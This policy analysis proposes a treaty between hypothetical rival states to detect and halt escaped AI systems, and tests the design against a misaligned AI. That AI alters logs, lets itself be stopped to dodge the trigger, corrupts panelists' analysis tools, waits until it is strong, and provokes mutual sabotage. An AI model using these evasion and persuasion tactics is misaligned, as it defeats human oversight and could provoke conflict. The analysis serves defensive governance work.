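*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, proposes sharing AI incidents, among other measures. The closest existing duties to announce training runs are domestic, with notices going to a regulator rather than a rival state. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to tell the American government about planned runs above a compute threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since August 2025, a developer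 in the European market has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's threshold. The US-China channel agreed in September 2026 is for incidents, and neither government has published a message format for it.

A notice of a large training run would explain a sudden rise in a data centre's power use, which a suspicious rival might otherwise read as a sign of a secret military project. But it would also reveal something about a company's progress and might push competitors to hurry. A missile launch is easier to announce because the other side's satellites will see it anyway. A and B could start by announcing planned shutdowns, large tests and failures that may cross the border. Once the monitoring body can check power readings, they could add training runs, stating only a broad size band.

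Their draft clause already requires each government to tell the other when an operator disconnects a model that nobody will take responsibility for. The form below would work for both those notices and routine ones, and the example uses the invented case.

| Line | What the sender fills in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serial number, time, and whether this is a first notice, an update or a cancellation | A-0412, 9 March, 06:10 UTC, first notice |
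| 2 | Planned training run, planned test, planned shutdown or unplanned failure | Unplanned failure: a model running without a known customer |
| 3 | Place, size band, start and expected end | One data centre, 100 to 500 servers, found 05:20, power off 05:50, end unknown |
| 4 | What the other side may see, and what the sender asks of it | Traffic from the attached addresses. Please keep logs and search for copies |
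| 5 | What is still unknown, whom to call, and when the next message will come | Origin and number of copies. Duty engineer, line 2. Next message by 08:10 |

In the invented case, the software turned up in B four hours after A found it, so this notice would have given B's engineers about three hours to look for it. The form has no line for blame or motive. The two states should also agree that a notice is not an admission of fault and that neither will publish the other's notices. Otherwise, officials will wait for lawyers before sending one. A state could still send a false notice to disguise an attack as an accident, so B should check line 4 against its own networks before it believes line 2.

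### Why working-level contact can outlast a quarrel

Winkler's dissertation *Cold War at sea* concludes that the navy channel changed the two fleets' behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did, and that it became their countries' only direct military contact after relations worsened. The channel survived partly because the Soviet navy valued dealing with the US Navy as an equal, which no other Soviet service could do. The review meetings were also already scheduled, so somebody had to decide to cancel them, and they attracted too little attention for cancelling to make much of a political point. American and Russian officers still held them in 2016 and 2017, after Russia had annexed Crimea, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* and the U.S. Navy.

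Leaders have still interrupted such contacts. In 1985 the American defence secretary postponed the naval review for six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany. Washington and Beijing suspended military contacts for more than a year after their aircraft collided in 2001. In August 2022 China cancelled the maritime safety talks because Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Russia stopped its New START notices because of American support for Ukraine, not because of any fault in the notices.

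A and B could make this harder by putting their routine notices in a separate agreement, signed for both heads of government. A state that withdrew from the emergency agreement would then have to decide separately to stop the notices, as Russia would with the 1988 launch agreement. If it did, the other side would know within a day or so, whereas an untested hotline can be broken for months without anyone noticing.

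## Testing the whole design against an AI that exploits rivalries

Suppose States A and B combine their trigger, monitors, vote, halt and hotline in one agreement. Before signing, they ask some of their engineers to attack it on paper. The engineers play a misaligned AI system that tries to keep running and can exploit the two states' distrust of each other.

The specimen agreement changes the earlier draft clause in two main ways. Five people judge the evidence instead of three, so an adversary has to win over more of them. The halt lasts 72 hours instead of 24, so inspectors have longer to examine each site.

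| Part | What the specimen provides |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Within 72 hours, operators at ten sites find running models that no named person stops, and the models share an origin or are communicating |
| Monitoring | Server logs, plus power and network readings from equipment that shares no software with the servers |
| Panel | One engineer from A, one from B and three from other countries have four hours to decide. Three votes of the five start the halt |
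| Halt | Each state with an affected site cuts the power to its listed data centres for 24 hours and keeps their outside links off for another 48 |
| Hotline | Signed text messages, with standard replies that duty officers may send at once. Silence does not delay the halt |
| Sunset | A halt cannot restart on the same evidence. The power to order halts lapses after five years unless both states renew it, but monitoring continues |

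### How an AI could use the rivalry against each part

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a fictional campaign of this kind. An American company's misaligned system, Agent-4, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allies with the leading Chinese model. By the time American officials test Agent-4, it has altered its logs, and it casts suspicion on the model examining it. The results are ambiguous, but the US government shuts Agent-4 down. Chinese experts then use their own model to interpret the American results, and it steers them towards the view that the US government shut Agent-4 down because it would not serve American dominance. Agent-4 later offers itself to dozens of other governments with the same story.

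A story is no evidence that these methods would work, but it is specific enough to check a design against.

| Part | How an AI might use the rivalry | What holds | What fails | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Persuade one government to adopt it as a national asset | Copies that nobody can stop still count | Copies that a government vouches for do not | Officials defend a model whose developer has shut it down |
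| Monitoring | Hint to each side that the other doctors its readings | Both states receive the same signed records from two kinds of source | Exempt military sites stay hidden | Accusations of forgery that name no record |
| Panel | Give each member a different reason to hesitate | Two refusals cannot block a halt | Three can | Members who have not met repeat the same unusual argument |
| Halt | Tell each side that the other kept its best sites running | Power readings show who has complied | A government that believes the lie may restart early | One side demands an early end and cites a leak |
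| Hotline | Jam it, or spread rumours that contradict it | Signatures expose forgeries, and the halt does not wait for a reply | Leaders may disbelieve genuine messages | Leaders switch to private channels |
| Sunset | Stay quiet until the renewal talks, then encourage both sides to raise their price | Monitoring continues | The power to halt lapses | Talks stall over an unrelated dispute |

The most serious gap is in the trigger, which depends on whether a named person can stop the model. A patient AI could let itself be stopped. If B's government adopts the system, a minister can switch it off in front of witnesses and start it again the next morning. Under the clause, the system then counts as B's property, however many copies are running.

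A and B could narrow the gap by agreeing that if a developer shuts down its own model as unsafe, neither side will run that model until the panel has examined it. The rule should depend on the developer's decision, because otherwise A could stop B's best model by declaring it dangerous. The rule would not cover a model whose developer never noticed anything wrong.

### When one campaign reaches the whole panel

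With each member recognising a real emergency with probability 0.8 and judging independently, the panel responds to 94 percent of them. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one campaign sways all five members against acting. The panel responds only if the campaign fails and at least three members recognise the emergency:

0.9 × 0.942 ≈ 85 percent.

Adding members does not make up for the loss. A panel of eleven that needs six votes responds to 89 percent of emergencies, and no panel of any size can exceed 90 percent, because the campaign persuades every member one time in ten. Halving the campaign's chance of success would help the five-member panel about as much as adding six members.

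Shared influence weakens the protection against false triggers even more. Five independent members, each wrong 2 percent of the time, would start a halt in one of every 13,000 false emergencies. If a campaign has even a 1 percent chance of persuading all of them to act, the rate rises to about one in 100.

The same source might influence several members without their knowing it. Engineers with four hours to read logs from ten sites will probably use AI to analyse them, and people from five countries may use it to translate. The table below assumes a 10 percent chance that an adversary corrupts a tool so that its users vote no in a real emergency, and a 1 percent chance that the adversary makes them vote yes in a false alarm.

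| The panel's AI tools | Real emergencies that get a response | False ones that do |
|---|---|---|
| No tampering | 94 percent | 1 in 13,000 |
| All five members share one tool | 85 percent | 1 in 100 |
| Five tools, each with the same independent risk | 86 percent | 1 in 4,000 |
| Five tools, and the adversary can corrupt only one | 93 percent | 1 in 10,000 |

If every tool is equally easy to corrupt, using five of them hardly improves the response to real emergencies, but it makes false triggers about 40 times rarer. If the adversary has to concentrate on one tool, using five helps with both.

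The escaped model would be the worst tool to use, but even tools from different companies may make the same mistake. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that in April 2025 observers worked out a formula that would produce the Trump administration's new tariffs, and that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. This shows how several models can lead people to the same bad answer, though it doesn't prove that officials consulted a chatbot.

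A and B can reduce shared influence in several ways. Each panel member should study the raw power readings and record a private vote before opening any AI analysis or talking to the others. At least one member should work without AI throughout. Interpreters from both countries should separately check the translation of any message that could change a vote. Members should declare their tools beforehand and stop using any built on the suspect model.

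The two states can also test whether their engineers rely on AI too much. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes showing staff deliberate mistakes that seem to come from their AI system and seeing who catches them by checking other data. A and B could include such mistakes in their monthly hotline drills.

### How well AI persuades people

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The most persuasive, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's agreement with a statement by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. With extra training, a small model that anyone can download became as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o, so a persuader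 doesn't need a large data centre. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

People who already have a side may be harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

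Survey opinions differ from panel votes, but small shifts could matter on a panel too. If a campaign lowered each member's chance of recognising a real emergency from 0.8 to 0.7, the five-member panel would respond to 84 percent of real emergencies. That is as bad as a 10 percent risk of losing the whole panel. In this case a larger panel does help, because the members still err independently. A panel of eleven would respond to 92 percent.

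Models in the 2025 experiments persuaded best when they filled their arguments with facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. This supports requiring anyone who disputes the evidence to name a specific record, because a panel that checks the record has a chance of catching a false claim.

An AI may be able to stall a response without changing anyone's mind. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults. Talking to an AI model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI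 could therefore look for officials in B who already distrust A and encourage them to object, which is easier than converting the officials who favour a halt.

The people in these experiments were paid to talk to a persuasive chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary use. It gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, the assistant argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these users' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, or 21 points. The subject never came up for four in ten users of the stealthy assistant, and the group as a whole rated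 the assistant as more biased.

This is reassuring about a slow campaign through the assistants that officials use for everyday work. It is less reassuring about the panel, whose members will ask their tools directly about the emergency and expect long, detailed answers, so a tool could try to persuade them right away. Velez and colleagues also relied only on instructions to the model and did not train it to persuade.

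### How officials and soldiers respond to AI advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young members of the public who had attended university. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets changed theirs about 40 percent less often. Kahn and colleagues think military training helps people judge how far to trust such advice.

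The cadets had also been right in 77 percent of practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still in testing. An AI might therefore influence trained people more with a forged or outdated test certificate than with a clever argument. The panel should check for itself who tested a tool, and when.

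People's beliefs about AI may also affect how they act in a crisis. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, put national security professionals through a simulated emergency. According to the VCU Wilder School, where he teaches, most of the almost 700 participants thought AI could enhance human abilities. A small group who thought it could replace their profession entirely responded recklessly to a threat that involved AI. A and B might ask about such beliefs when they choose panel members, though a small subgroup in one simulation is weak evidence for excluding anyone.

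None of these studies had an AI system try to turn officials of rival governments against each other. The large experiments measured persuasion of the public, and the experiment with cadets measured reliance on advice. The results make a successful campaign plausible, but the 10 percent in the calculation above cannot be derived from them.

### What happened in exercises about loss of control

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises, begun in spring 2025, in which RAND rehearsed this kind of emergency. The 50 participants played senior American officials advising the president. Seven were current or former top officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

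The scenario opened after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. One game week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw no way to do both. An AI that kept suspicion on China for a week would therefore have a week without the cooperation most likely to stop it, and might also start a war.

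Players in all four exercises looked for steps that made sense no matter who was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. The specimen's halt is a step of this kind, because its trigger does not depend on who is to blame. But the players doubted that the government could shut down selected systems, and didn't know which were most at risk. They also wanted a back channel to China in place before any crisis.

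These findings come from only one side. Nobody played China, so the exercises could not show whether Beijing would have cooperated. Nobody played the AI either. In the second turn, Smith and colleagues told every group that AI agents were responsible, which is the fact A and B would be arguing about.

European officials had similar difficulties with a different scenario. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*) ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials per exercise. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the model's developer. Without an agreed threshold, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also found international negotiation too slow during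 the crisis.

That supports agreeing on a trigger in advance, although the scenario involved criminals rather than an AI out of control. It also reveals a domestic obstacle, since acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of government. B's ministers would face the same embarrassment over a model they had adopted.

A more direct test would give separate teams the roles of A, B and the AI, and run the same crisis with and without the specimen agreement. The organisers would record whether the halt started, how long it took and whom each side blamed. RAND's format needs no preparation by the players, and Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year. Twenty runs of each version would reveal only a large difference, but nobody yet knows whether there is one.

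### Objections to the agreement

An AI that can trigger the agreement can use it as a weapon. It could force a halt when A's defences depend on a listed data centre, or cause repeated halts until voters demand an end to them. The trigger offers some protection, because an AI that really puts ten connected copies beyond anyone's control has created the emergency the agreement is for, and has shown inspectors where to look. Forged records are a greater danger, which is why the specimen requires two kinds of source. A and B should also keep the systems they use to track an escaped AI away from the listed sites. They cannot remove the risk that somebody triggers a halt at a bad time, so they should list only sites that both countries could do without for three days.

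The AI might also corrupt the agreement before anyone signs it. Lawyers on both sides will probably use AI to compare drafts, translate them and compile the list of sites, and a small change to a definition could exempt the servers that matter. A short text helps because people can read all of it. Each side should have its own lawyers check both language versions without AI, then ask a third country's engineers to look for ways around the clauses. These checks may still leave in a loophole that both governments want, such as the exemption for military sites, and an AI would only have had to encourage them to include it.

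A third difficulty is that a capable AI can behave well while it is weak and act against the agreement only when it is sure to win. By then a 72-hour halt is too late, and nothing else in the specimen would stop a system that strong. But waiting is risky for the AI, because the developer may retrain it, replace it or discover its aims. If the chance of that is 5 percent a month, the system has a 54 percent chance of lasting a year and a 29 percent chance of lasting two. In the story, Agent-4 acts because it expects to lose its position. The agreement is most useful against systems that have to act early, so it needs to be paired with research on detecting hidden aims.

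Finally, an AI can study fixed rules and plan around them. If it knows the threshold is ten sites, it can stop at nine, and if it knows who sits on the panel, it can spend years trying to influence them. A and B can keep the rules public but make their application unpredictable, with surprise inspections and a panel drawn by lot. Secret rules would not solve the problem, since each government needs to know what it has promised, and an AI might steal the rules anyway.

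Suppose they draw the three outside members from a pool of 30 on the day, and an AI has already won over six of the 30. If B's member also refuses to act, the AI needs two of the three outsiders to block the halt. Its chance of getting them is

(C(6, 2) × 24 + C(6, 3)) / C(30, 3) = 380 / 4,060 ≈ 9 percent.

With a fixed panel, the AI would have needed to win over only two people. The lottery gives no protection if all 30 people use the same corrupted tool. If an AI stops at nine sites, the agreement still requires the factions to talk when there is any other evidence of danger, though talking may not lead to action.

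### Threatened sabotage as an alternative

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states rely on threats instead of an agreement to halt. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries to dominate its rivals through AI, or risks losing control of its AI, should expect those rivals to disable its project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and in the extreme case bomb these sites. The proposal is modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would suffer.

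They think rivals will not keep a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, and without verification each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on with its own. Threats need no treaty, because each state only has to recognise that its projects are vulnerable. Their criticism is strong against a halt lasting years but weaker against one lasting 72 hours, because power readings show within minutes whether a listed site has stopped, though a hidden site could still keep running.

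Sabotage would be easier for an AI to provoke than a halt under the specimen, which requires three of five people to agree. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival believes that it poses an unacceptable risk, so one rival's belief is enough. With the same 2 percent error rate, at least one of two states would act on about one in 25 false emergencies, even before an AI tries to mislead them. A mistaken halt loses three days of computing, whereas a mistaken act of sabotage is an attack on another country.

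In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought the first country to develop very advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. To provoke such a response, an AI might therefore tell A that B is weeks from this breakthrough and leave A no time to check.

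Sabotage is also hard to attribute. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which helps conceal many cyberattacks. A misaligned AI could exploit this by spoiling a run in B and letting B blame A, or by damaging its own successor and letting everyone blame a software fault. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree on what each kind of attack means so that nobody overreacts, but that helps only when a state knows who attacked it.

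Threatened sabotage does better against an AI that is trying to prevent any response, because the AI has no panel to sway or clause to study and would have to reassure every rival government at once. But sabotage is a poor remedy for an escape. An attack on B's largest data centre would not affect copies on rented servers in 20 other countries, and may destroy the logs that would help to find them.

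States that sign the specimen could still sabotage each other, and that threat might make them take the panel more seriously. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat to obtain inspections, so that rivals don't attack ordinary services by mistake. A and B could add a promise not to attack each other's data centres while the panel deliberates or a halt is in force. A government that feared the other's project would then have to bring its evidence to the panel first, and an AI trying to start a war would have to keep its story convincing for at least four hours while five engineers checked it.
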